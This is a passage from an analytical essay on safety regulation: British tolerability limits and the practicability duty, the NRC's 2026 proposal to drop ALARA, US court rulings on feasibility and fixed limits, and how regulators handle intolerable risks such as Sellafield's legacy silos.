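Aviation regulators divided a total among its parts, a step that other industries often miss. Stanley and colleagues are safety consultants who work with chemical plants and similar sites. Engineers at these sites commonly examine one accident scenario at a time, estimating how often it would start and how likely each safeguard is to fail. They then compare the result with a target to decide whether the plant needs a more reliable shutdown system. HSE's limits cover the risk from all hazards together, so an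 engineer who compares a single scenario with them will get the wrong answer.

Suppose a plant has 30 possible accidents and each gives the same operator a one in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. Each risk is a tenth of the worker limit, so an engineer who checks them separately would pass all 30. But the operator's total risk is three in 1,000, three times the limit.

Stanley and colleagues also find engineers making the opposite mistake by confusing individual and societal risk. Suppose an accident that would kill 20 workers has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Each worker's risk is one in 10,000, which is within the individual limit of one in 1,000. An engineer who multiplies the risk by 20 gets one in 500, compares that with the individual limit, and wrongly concludes that the risk is intolerable. The accident is also within HSE's line for large accidents, which sets the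 limit for 20 deaths at one in 2,000 a year. The company might still have to reduce the risk under ALARP, but the mistake could lead it to spend a great deal on a shutdown system to meet a limit it already meets.

Companies on British major-hazard sites set their own targets, although HSE usually expects these to be at least as strict as HSE's. The evidence that companies often get this wrong comes mostly from the consultants' experience, but it is consistent with a 2009 report in which HSE found that companies generally justified such targets poorly. A limit should state which hazards it covers, who is exposed and over what period, because "one in 10,000" alone could mean any of several very different requirements.

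### How absolute the limits are

HSE admits that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly chance of a fatal accident was about one in 13,000 in agriculture, one in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, one in 21,000 in construction, and one in 389,000 in the service sector. The average construction worker's risk could have been 21 times as high before it reached the limit of one in 1,000. Workers in the most dangerous jobs faced more risk than these averages show, but the gap is still very large.

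HSE gives two reasons for the gap. It derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries can keep risks well below them. Also, hazards that put individuals at such high risk usually cause public concern, which leads the regulator to act before anyone reaches the limit. Concern can also lead to action when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk to the British public from gas was about one in 1.5 million, within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in danger.

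Cost influences the limits for new housing near chemical plants more directly. HSE normally advises against a significant development if the risk to a hypothetical resident is above ten in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. HSE says this is because refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, whereas making an existing development with a similar risk safer can be expensive. It therefore applies a stricter standard to new houses than to existing ones, even though the residents of both could be equally exposed.

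The old limits on chemicals in workplace air depended partly on feasibility. For a substance with a safe level, HSE started from the highest exposure with no observed harmful effect and divided it by a safety factor. It adopted the result as an "occupational exposure standard" only if employers could meet it by following good practice. If they could not, HSE could set a maximum exposure limit instead, based on what was practicable in the hardest case. It also normally used maximum exposure limits for substances with serious effects and no identifiable safe level.

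A maximum exposure limit therefore reflected the worst-placed users of a substance, and an employer with an easier process could meet it with little effort. HSE warns that these limits do not correspond to its risk thresholds of one in 1,000 and one in a million. For most substances, it lacked the data to convert an exposure into a probability of harm. Exposures to two chemicals could therefore both be at the legal limit while one was far more dangerous than the other.

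HSE's limits on the risk of death are also only guidelines. A dutyholder cannot exceed them solely because meeting them would be too expensive, but a regulator can adapt them. A legal dose limit is firmer, and the US provides an example of what can happen when a regulator decides to rely more heavily on one.

### The US proposal to drop the practicability duty

The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said both lack a "sound scientific basis" and asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits instead.

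The NRC considered a system that relied mainly on limits, in which inspectors would concentrate on checking that doses were below them. It decided that the science did not support such a system. A limit fully protects people on its own only if doses below it are harmless. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that if there is a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the US worker limit. The NRC also found no suitable replacement for the linear model, so it proposes to keep using that model.

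Under the graded approach that would replace ALARA, NRC guidance would describe one acceptable set of dose levels and the measures required at each, such as shielding or more detailed work planning. Someone would still have to judge what is reasonable, but the regulator would make most of those judgments in advance instead of leaving them to the plant and its inspector each time.

The NRC mainly argues that ALARA no longer sets a clear point at which plants can stop reducing doses. The duty is supposed to balance dose against cost, but the agency says plants came to feel that they had to use any available means of reducing a dose. Companies vary widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and they generally pay much more than the NRC's guideline value. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation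 safety rule* (2026), similarly says that people disagree about what is reasonable. Minimising dose can even be harmful. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that a worker in full protective equipment and a respirator moves more slowly and could suffer heat stress that is worse than the small dose the equipment prevents.

Critics reply that these are reasons to apply ALARA properly. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says the duty already allows trade-offs and the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify "reasonable" and keep the principle, though she is open to persuasion that the graded approach will work as well. The NRC defended ALARA in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish it and said compliance meant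 taking reasonable measures, not reaching the lowest possible dose. It says this description is still correct but another clarification would not fix the problem permanently.

The NRC's draft analysis estimates savings of about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, plus just under $1 million for federal and state regulators, which is small for a problem the agency associates with "great economic costs". One reason may be that existing plants would not have to change anything. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects no major changes at the large reactors already operating, and thinks the main benefit will go to companies designing smaller new ones. The draft analysis did not quantify every benefit, so the savings from new designs could be larger.

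Whether doses would rise depends on how much ALARA is keeping them down now. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, because working in areas of higher radiation is slow and expensive. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also says plants will keep trying to reduce them. Lyman thinks the change would remove an incentive to maintain the practices that protect people. Plants have a commercial reason to avoid high doses that cost them money, but not to pay for reductions that would benefit only workers or neighbours.

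Around 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, but the US kept its limit at 50. McDermott reports that the NRC decided a cut was not justified because changing the rules would be costly and workers were already receiving less than the recommended level. Average doses had stayed well below the limit with ALARA in place, so if the agency now removes ALARA, it also removes part of the reason for thinking that the high limit was harmless. Higley suggests that the US may then need to adopt the international limit.

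Nieh says the standards for workers and the public are not changing. The main numerical limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their plant took specified precautions and their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. Plants could also apply for higher public dose limits in particular cases. The emissions standard would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. The NRC expects real doses to be much lower because people live farther away, but on the linear model the permitted risk to that hypothetical person would be two and a half times as high.

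According to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC proposes removing ALARA from radiation protection rules* (2026), the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, and the public could comment until 31 August. Michigan Public reported in August that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The NRC had not announced a final version by early December, so ALARA still applies to the plants it regulates. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

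## How to choose between a practicability test and a fixed limit

Congress left the NRC room to weigh dose limits against ALARA. For other hazards, Congress made more of the choice itself, and it chose differently for workplace chemicals, air pollution and food. Judges then had to decide how far each regulator could consider cost.

### Reducing a significant risk as far as is feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to set limits on toxic substances so that, "to the extent feasible", no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it set each limit at the lowest level industry could reach and still survive. In 1978 it used this policy to cut the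 limit for benzene, an ingredient of petrol that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980, in a case usually called *Benzene*. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a *significant risk* at 10 ppm before considering how much lower employers could go. Stevens argued that without this finding, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, because workplaces contain thousands of known or suspected carcinogens.

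Stevens did not draw an exact line. He thought a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well be concerned about a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a guide to when it may start to regulate. HSE's limit of tolerability for workers, at which the work should in principle stop, is also one in a thousand, but per year, which is about 45 times as much risk.

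An industry witness had estimated that the old benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 of them would die if they all worked for 45 years, or one in 2,000. That is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one that might be significant, so OSHA could perhaps have won with the industry's own figures. It lost because it had not found that the risk was significant. Stevens put the burden of proof on the agency, though he allowed it to rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. OSHA did the missing analysis and issued the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

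Textile companies wanted OSHA to show that the benefits of a new limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, justified the cost. In *Cotton Dust* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that once OSHA has found a significant risk, it need not compare costs and benefits because Congress had already done so when it wrote the Act. OSHA still had to find a significant risk first. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills was biologically active, but OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce.

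"Feasible" and "reasonably practicable" both depend on what can be done, but they excuse further precautions on different grounds. A British dutyholder can refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, however rich the industry. US companies cannot use that argument to defeat a feasible limit, but OSHA has to stop tightening a limit when going further would threaten an industry's survival, however much harm remains. In the benzene case, Justice Powell wanted a test closer to *Edwards*, one that would have ruled out spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits.

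In the United States, OSHA judges feasibility when it writes a rule, and employers receive a numerical limit. In Britain, the employer has to judge feasibility for its own site and defend that judgement to an inspector.

### Setting a safe level first and counting cost afterwards

The Clean Air Act used to require emission standards for hazardous pollutants to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This was hard to apply to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, because it is a carcinogen with no known safe level. Environmental campaigners argued that only zero emissions would comply, but a zero-emissions rule could have closed the industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead limited emissions to the level the best available technology could achieve, and in 1985 it dropped a plan for a tighter standard, partly because of the cost.

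A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). It held that the EPA must first decide what level of emissions is safe, meaning that its risk is acceptable, without considering cost or technical feasibility. The EPA may consider them afterwards, when it decides how far below that level to set the limit to provide a margin of safety.

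In 1989, the EPA presumed that the person most exposed to a hazardous air pollutant should face a lifetime cancer risk from it of no more than about one in 10,000, and aimed to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. But in the 20 years to 1990, it had issued standards for only seven of these pollutants, partly because it was so hard to say what was safe. Congress then changed the law, so the EPA now starts with the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account, and later checks whether the remaining risk calls for a stricter standard.

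A week after the vinyl chloride ruling, the same court applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Under a rule adopted in 1985, the NRC would order changes to existing plants only if the benefits justified the cost. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) struck the rule down because it could have let cost influence what counted as "adequate protection", the basic level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The NRC replaced it in 1988 with a rule that excludes cost from any decision to define or ensure adequate protection. For improvements beyond that level, the new rule still requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. The court upheld this version in 1989.

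The NRC has never reduced adequate protection to a single number, so a court would struggle to tell whether cost had influenced the agency's judgment of what is adequate. An agency that knows a certain level of protection would close half the plants it regulates may sincerely conclude that a slightly lower level is adequate. A ban on considering cost is easier to enforce when the regulator has to publish a figure and defend it on health grounds.

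US drinking water law makes the EPA publish two numbers for a contaminant. As a ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987) explains, the EPA sets a health goal without regard to practical obstacles, then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. For benzene, the goal is zero and the limit is five parts per billion. Water companies only have to meet the limit, but anyone can see how much protection the EPA gave up because of practical difficulties.

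### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, prohibits the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of cost or the size of the risk. A later version covers dyes. The FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in nine million and one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that these risks were trivial but held that the clause had no exception for them.

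Better testing makes such a rule stricter over time without anyone deciding to tighten it. Chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, and toxicologists found more substances that cause tumours in animals at high doses. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The replacement standard requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an additional margin for infants and children (Keating 2018, *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*). It still excludes cost, but regulators no longer have to treat every trace as unsafe.

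The original clause still applies to additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats through a process that the FDA says does not occur in humans. Food companies had two years to switch to other colourings. By contrast, when the FDA proposed in 1977 to ban saccharin because of bladder tumours in rats, Congress blocked the ban within months. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market.

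### The European challenge to the British duty

The British practicability test once seemed to conflict with European law. A 1989 directive requires employers to "ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to the work". Governments may limit this responsibility only for events that were unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events that the employer could not have avoided even with all due care. The European Commission argued that Britain had added its own exception, because an employer could escape responsibility for a foreseeable injury by showing that prevention would have cost too much.

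The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007). It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every injury regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. Britain's win was narrow because the court did not endorse gross disproportion as the right test.

The Commission's version would not have been a fixed limit on risk either, because a fixed limit restricts risk before anyone is hurt. An employer who is liable for every injury has a strong reason to prevent injuries, but can still choose to run a large risk and pay for any injuries that result.

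### Does a feasibility test ignore what safety is worth?

American scholars have disagreed about whether regulators should use feasibility at all. *Against Feasibility Analysis* (Masur and Posner, 2010) argues that it has no moral justification and leads to both over-regulation and under-regulation, because the regulator asks what an industry can afford without comparing the cost with the harm prevented. The regulator may therefore make a rich industry spend heavily for little benefit, but not require a poor one to spend a modest sum that would save many lives.

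David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, defended feasibility in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005). He thinks regulators should reduce serious hazards as far as they can without causing widespread plant closures. He answered its critics in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011).

Both sides discuss OSHA's limit on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen found in some plating and welding work. In 2004, OSHA proposed cutting the limit from 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 1, but its *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) set the limit at 5. According to Driesen, OSHA had concluded that a stricter limit would destroy at least one industry. The ranges in the table are OSHA's estimates, in millions of dollars a year, which Driesen took from his opponents' article. The last two columns show what each step adds to the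 one above it, based on the midpoints of those ranges.

| Limit (micrograms) | Total cost | Total benefit | Extra cost of this step | Extra benefit of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109–112 | 13–288 | 111 | 151 |
| 10 | 165–170 | 25–584 | 57 | 154 |
| 5 | 273–282 | 36–896 | 110 | 162 |
| 1 | 552–570 | 53–1,382 | 284 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 996–1,033 | 57–1,496 | 454 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 1,762–1,815 | 60–1,587 | 774 | 47 |

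Masur and Posner can find support for both of their charges here. If the lowest benefit estimates are right, OSHA made industry spend over $270 million a year for $36 million of benefit. If the highest are right, tightening the limit from 5 to 1 would have added $486 million of benefit for about $280 million, and OSHA rejected the lower limit to protect one industry.

Driesen replies that this assumes what they need to prove. They define over-regulation as spending more than the benefits are worth, so any rule that departs from cost-benefit analysis is wrong by definition. He asks whether a regulator should spend $10 million to prevent one painful death from cancer. He would spend it if the money came from adding $10 to the price of a million televisions, because hardly anyone would notice. If the spending would put 10,000 people out of work, he thinks a regulator could reasonably refuse.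 A cost-benefit analysis normally treats the two cases alike because the total is the same.

The chromium rule is closer to the television case. Even if consumers paid the whole cost, each of the roughly 300 million Americans at the time would pay less than a dollar a year, while a worker with lung cancer may lose decades of life. Masur and Posner answer that cost-benefit analysis can include the hardship of losing a job if that matters. Driesen points out that the analyst would then have to predict job losses, which means doing the feasibility analysis anyway.

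Small costs still deserve some weight because they add up. If rules like the television one raised the price of a hundred products by $10 each, a household that bought them all would pay an extra $1,000. The regulator's time is limited too. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, a 1981 article, argues that regulating more substances less strictly would probably cost less per death averted, on average, than regulating a few strictly. Driesen accepts that legislators should review the combined cost of whole programmes, but would not make an agency do this for each rule.

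Driesen's other main argument is that OSHA could not have used cost-benefit analysis to choose a limit. For five of the six limits, the cost falls within the range of possible benefits, whereas the feasibility test clearly supported a limit of 5. He overstates this a little. Moving from 1 to 0.5 would cost about $450 million and add at most $114 million of benefit, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject that step unless the health benefits OSHA could not price were very large. Using the midpoints of the benefit ranges, the analyst would choose 5, as OSHA did. But Driesen sees no reason to trust the midpoints, and on the lowest benefit estimates even a limit of 20 would not be worth its cost.

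The British test could have produced a stricter limit than OSHA's. On the midpoint estimates, the step from 5 to 1 costs only 1.1 times its benefit, which is far from gross disproportion. The step to 0.5 costs nearly eight times its benefit, well above the factor of three Locke suggested for workers. These national totals suggest a limit of 1, though only roughly, because a British inspector would assess each employer separately. Keating says that a feasibility standard normally tolerates less risk than a cost-benefit one, but this may not hold when one fragile industry prevents a stricter limit for everyone.

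OSHA could have avoided this by setting different limits for different industries, as campaigners asked. Masur and Posner object that an agency can then get the answer it wants by redefining an industry. Driesen shows that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. When a court reviewed a ban on asbestos products, the cost per life saved was about $2 million to $4 million across all the products, but $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone.

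Keating defends feasibility tests by arguing that people are separate, so small gains to many consumers cannot make up for one person's death. This is a good reason to give safety extra weight, but it supports a fixed limit better than a feasibility test. A worker in a struggling industry has as strong a claim to protection as one in a profitable industry, yet a feasibility test protects the first worker less. Driesen admits that this is troubling and suggests that regulators can often compensate by being stricter with other industries. That works for pollution from many sources, but it doesn't help someone whose exposure all comes from one employer.

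### What favours each kind of requirement

The statutes and the dispute over them suggest six things to consider:

- **Severity and reversibility.** A fixed limit suits harm that is fatal, permanent or widespread, because a practicability test allows any level of risk once the reasonable measures run out. The test is usually enough for harm that people recover from or that money can put right.
- **Consent.** People who did not choose a risk and gain little from it have the strongest claim to a limit. HSE's is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Consent counts for less when workers do not understand the danger or have no other job to go to.
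- **Measurability.** A limit is easy to enforce on something an inspector can measure, such as benzene in the air. If the risk comes only from a disputed model, people will argue about the model, as the EPA found with air pollutants. A regulator may then do better to require specific precautions, or to limit something measurable that is closely related to the risk.
- **Existing good practice.** A practicability test works well when engineers already know which controls are effective and what they cost. Without that knowledge, the regulator depends on the dutyholder's account of what is possible. A limit does not solve the problem by itself, because a new hazard is often hard to measure as well.
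- **Substitutes.** A strict limit or a ban costs little if people can switch to something safer, as they could with Red No. 3. Without a substitute, the public may lose something it values, and the rule may not survive, as with saccharin.
- **Invention.** A strict limit can make companies develop controls that do not yet exist. OSHA did this with vinyl chloride in 1974, when manufacturers said they could not meet a limit of 1 ppm. A court upheld it and they soon complied. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a paper on a campaign website, lists vinyl chloride among the rules whose costs regulators overestimated because companies found cheaper methods. But a limit that nobody can find a way to meet closes the industry. A practicability test avoids that danger but gives companies less reason to invent, since a company that develops a better control may then have to use it.

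These considerations often conflict. Chromium causes fatal cancers and is easy to measure in the air, which favours a limit, but a strict one would put some industries out of business. The two 1987 rulings suggest combining a limit with a practicability test, as Britain does, but without considering cost when setting the ceiling. The legislature has to be willing to let an activity stop if its risk cannot be brought below the ceiling. Congress was unwilling to do this when the activity was sweetening drinks with saccharin.

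## What to do when a risk is as low as practicable and still intolerable

A dutyholder can take every reasonable precaution and still run a risk above the limit of tolerability. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. The practicability duty is the same above and below the limit. Apart from the legal dose limits, ONR's upper limits are policy for its own inspectors.

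The regulator can still stop the activity. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, an inspector can prohibit work that carries a risk of serious personal injury, whether or not the employer has broken the law. ONR says it will consider shutting the plant, or prohibiting or restricting the activity, when a risk is above one of its limits.

It therefore matters whether a limit is law or policy. A worker who receives 50 mSv of radiation in a year has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of eventually dying from it, and the employer is breaking the law because the dose is above the legal limit of 20 mSv. Another worker on the same site might have a 1 in 400 chance of dying in an explosion that year. If the employer has done everything reasonably practicable to prevent the explosion, it is complying with the law, and the worker's protection depends on an inspector deciding to use the power to prohibit.

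### When closing the plant would cost too much

Suppose 20 workers at a plant each face a 1 in 400 chance of being killed in any year, which is two and a half times HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. The operator has already taken all the cheaper precautions. The one remaining measure would bring each worker's risk down to the limit but cost £5 million a year.

The measure would prevent an average of 0.03 deaths a year (20 × (1/400 − 1/1,000)). If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, that is worth £60,000 a year. ONR starts from a disproportion factor of 10 for high risks, so the operator must spend up to £600,000 a year but may refuse to spend £5 million.

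Closing the plant would prevent all 0.05 expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at £100,000 a year, or £1 million with the factor of 10. ONR counts lost profit as a cost, so if the plant earns £20 million a year, closing it costs 20 times the most the operator could be required to spend under the practicability test. Even if ONR insisted on a higher factor because the risk is above the limit, it would have to be about 83 before the operator had to buy the measure, and 200 before it had to close the plant.

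If the same plant earned only £800,000 a year, it would have to close under the test. The workers at the profitable plant are in just as much danger, but their plant can stay open because it makes more money. This fits badly with ONR's rule that a firm cannot refuse a safety measure because it is unable to pay, since under the test a firm can use its profits to justify leaving workers in danger.

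With a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000, the operator would have to spend the £5 million or close. It would probably spend the money, since it would still make £15 million a year. If the operator had no way to reduce the risk, it would have to close the plant under the fixed limit but not under the practicability test.

Judges have accepted that a careful employer may sometimes have to stop work. In *Latimer v AEC Ltd* (1953), heavy rain had flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with water and oil. The employer spread sawdust but did not have enough for the whole floor. A worker slipped, injured himself and argued that the employer should have closed the factory. Lord Tucker asked whether the floor was so slippery that a reasonably prudent employer would have closed the factory rather than let people run the risk. The House of Lords found this unproven.

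Under *Latimer*, whether an employer must close depends on what a prudent employer would do after weighing the danger against the disruption, not on a fixed level of risk. A slippery floor after a flood is a much smaller danger than a 1 in 400 chance of death every year, so the employer's victory only weakly supports keeping the plant in the example open. The case was also about negligence, which the injured worker has to prove, whereas an employer prosecuted under the 1974 Act has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

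The US limit on hexavalent chromium is a numerical rule with the same gap. When OSHA chose its limit of 5 micrograms in 2006, it estimated that 10 to 45 of every 1,000 workers exposed at that level for 45 years would get lung cancer as a result. That is at least ten times OSHA's guide to a significant risk. OSHA acknowledged that the remaining risk was significant, but the Act gave it no separate ceiling on risk once it had reached the lowest feasible limit.

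Spread evenly over 45 years, OSHA's estimates are about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 1,000 a year. Lung cancer is usually fatal, so the highest estimate is close to HSE's limit of tolerability for workers. A British regulator might have classed the risk as just tolerable. OSHA, however, had no level of risk at which it had to ask whether the work should continue, though this doesn't necessarily mean the American workers were worse protected than British ones would have been.

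### Checking the estimate and changing the activity

Before closing anything, a regulator should check whether the risk estimate is right. Cautious assumptions compound, so a reported risk of 1 in 400 might actually be 1 in 1,600, which is within the limit. ONR accepts that a realistic estimate can sometimes lead to a safer decision than a cautious one. In a study of severe accidents, for example, very pessimistic assumptions can make it look as though no further measure would help. But ONR warns that a realistic estimate can miss a "cliff edge", a point at which a small change in the assumptions makes the consequences far worse.

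Rechecking the risk estimate is justified when someone has better data or a better model, and when the analyst looks for errors in both directions. An operator facing closure has a reason to look only for errors that made the risk seem too high. The regulator should keep using the existing estimate until the new one is ready, because otherwise the operator gains by delaying.

Better information does not make a plant safer by itself. HSE gives the example of a critical component that engineers inspect often. The inspections make them more certain of how likely the component is to fail, but that likelihood stays the same until somebody repairs or replaces the part.

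If the estimate holds up, the operator may be able to change the activity. HSE allows an activity in the top band to continue if the operator can modify it enough to bring the risk down, which can mean doing less of it. If both danger and profit in the example are proportional to operating hours, running the plant for 40% of its present hours would cut each worker's risk to 1 in 1,000 and leave a profit of £8 million. A fixed limit could require this reduction, but the practicability test would not, since the operator would lose £12 million to achieve a benefit worth £60,000.

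HSE lists the prohibition on raw lead glazes among its examples of intolerable risks, but potteries could continue because they had a safer way to make the same product. Glazes that contained raw lead compounds used to poison large numbers of workers. Manufacturers developed glazes with less lead, and others in which they melted the lead compounds, cooled them quickly into a glass and broke it into granules. The body absorbs much less lead from these granules. HSE explains that the new glazes became accepted good practice before the law made them compulsory.

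An operator can also lower the reported risk to each worker without reducing the expected number of deaths. If 50 people shared the 20 dangerous jobs equally, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the plant would meet the limit, but one person would still die every 20 years on average. HSE deals with this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person who does the job for a fixed amount of time, so an employer cannot meet the limit by regularly replacing workers.

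### When to ban an activity

HSE considers a ban in two situations. The first is when a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work in practice. HSE puts the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine in this category because the solid turns directly into vapour, which makes exposure very difficult to control.

This condition depends on both the calculated risk and how reliable the controls are. Suppose the operator in the example proposed a cheap procedure that would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000, but only if all 20 workers followed it perfectly on every shift. An inspector could reasonably decide that they would not, and treat the risk as still above the limit.

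In the second situation, experts think the controls are adequate but the public does not accept the risk. People may doubt that employers will always follow the precautions, or they may think that nobody should take the risk. HSE's example is a ban on employing anyone under 18 in certain jobs that could expose them to high levels of lead, such as smelting lead or making lead-acid batteries. Public consultation confirmed that people were still concerned about young workers doing these jobs.

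Public concern is a less predictable basis for a ban than a numerical limit, because it can change after a single accident. HSE tries to guard against this by looking for a view society has expressed through democratic processes and existing regulation. It says it rarely has to ban anything on either ground, because technology can now control most risks, and stricter regulation, such as licensing, often reassures the public.

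A ban does not remove a hazard that already exists. Asbestos is still in many buildings, and HSE points out that someone has to remove it before demolition. That work exposes people to some risk, but leaving the asbestos in place would expose more people when the building came down.

### Refusing a new plant and living with an old one

An intolerable risk is easiest to refuse before anyone has created it. A new nuclear facility is expected to meet all of ONR's upper limits at least, and ONR expects good practice to bring the risks into the broadly acceptable band. If a designer cannot meet the upper limits, ONR can withhold permission. The public loses whatever the plant would have provided, but nobody is left with a dangerous building or a store of radioactive waste. Refusal could still increase risk if the new plant would have replaced a more dangerous one.

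ONR sometimes allows an existing plant to operate above a risk limit for a time, provided the limit is not a legal one. ONR's 2024 framework requires the operator to show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and to have a clear plan to reduce it as quickly as is reasonably practicable. In its 2025 guide, ONR says that if an ageing plant's risk is intolerable, it expects the operator to stop "unless there is no safer alternative".

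These conditions can lead to different results. The operator in the example could argue that it meets the first part of the 2024 condition, because both the £5 million measure and closure are too expensive to be reasonably practicable. It would fail the 2025 condition, because closing the plant is safer than running it. The 2025 wording is better for a regulator, because the limit adds nothing to the practicability test if an operator can avoid closure by showing that closure is too expensive.

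ONR does not generally accept a short duration as the only justification for a higher risk. It also does not normally accept arguments based on a plant's short remaining life when the risk is above the limit. But some hazards cannot be switched off, and then the regulator has to accept an intolerable risk for as long as it takes to remove it.

### Sellafield's ponds and silos

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, has several waste stores of this kind. *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists two silos and a pond that pose an "intolerable" risk. They date from the 1950s and 1960s and do not meet modern construction standards. One, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, has been leaking contaminated water into the ground since 2019, at an estimated 2,100 litres a day. The site's operator, Sellafield Ltd, cannot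 fix the leak, which may continue until workers empty that part of the silo in the late 2040s or early 2050s. The operator and its regulators believe the leak, at its current rate, poses a low risk to workers and the public.

An order to stop using the silo would not help, because the danger comes from the waste inside it. If the order also stopped workers from removing the waste, the danger would last longer. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body that owns Sellafield Ltd, therefore uses the word "intolerable" to set priorities. The National Audit Office explains that when a risk is intolerable, reducing it must be the overriding factor in the NDA's decisions. When a risk is tolerable, the NDA can also consider factors such as lifetime cost.

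The NDA may even accept a higher risk for a while. Suppose a silo has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and emptying it would double that chance for ten years and then eliminate it. Over 30 years, the total chance of an accident is about 3% if workers leave the silo alone and about 2% if they empty it. A rule that forbade any increase above the limit would therefore make an accident more likely.

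A plan to remove a hazard quickly has to take into account the risks to workers on the site. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes a failure in September of the breathing-air supply for a job that involved entry in an air-fed suit. The back-up supply also failed, and the operators made an emergency evacuation.

The dates for emptying the three stores have changed repeatedly. The table gives the dates by which Sellafield was due to have removed most of the waste, as the National Audit Office reported them in 2024.

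| Store | Date set in 2011 | Forecast in 2018 | Date agreed by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 |
| First Generation Magnox Storage Pond | 2034 | 2033 | 2045 |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 2023 | 2030 | 2036 |

In 2011, the target date for the Magnox silo was 25 years away, and by 2024 it was 35 years away. Workers removed 23 boxes of waste from the silo in 2023–24, and the most optimistic plan is for them to remove 546 a year by the mid-2030s. Sellafield has found that it can safely pack more waste into each box, which could save about three and a half years.

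Some of the delay was hard to avoid, because the pandemic restricted work and essential equipment kept breaking down. But Sellafield also agreed with the Treasury in 2021 to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, though it had no workforce plan showing that it could do so without harming the site. In 2022 its own safety assurance team raised serious concerns that the workforce was becoming less capable, and staff shortages were increasingly forcing buildings to shut. Sellafield decided in late 2023 to put the workforce ahead of the promised cuts. The 2021 agreement is hard to reconcile with a policy that risk reduction overrides everything else.

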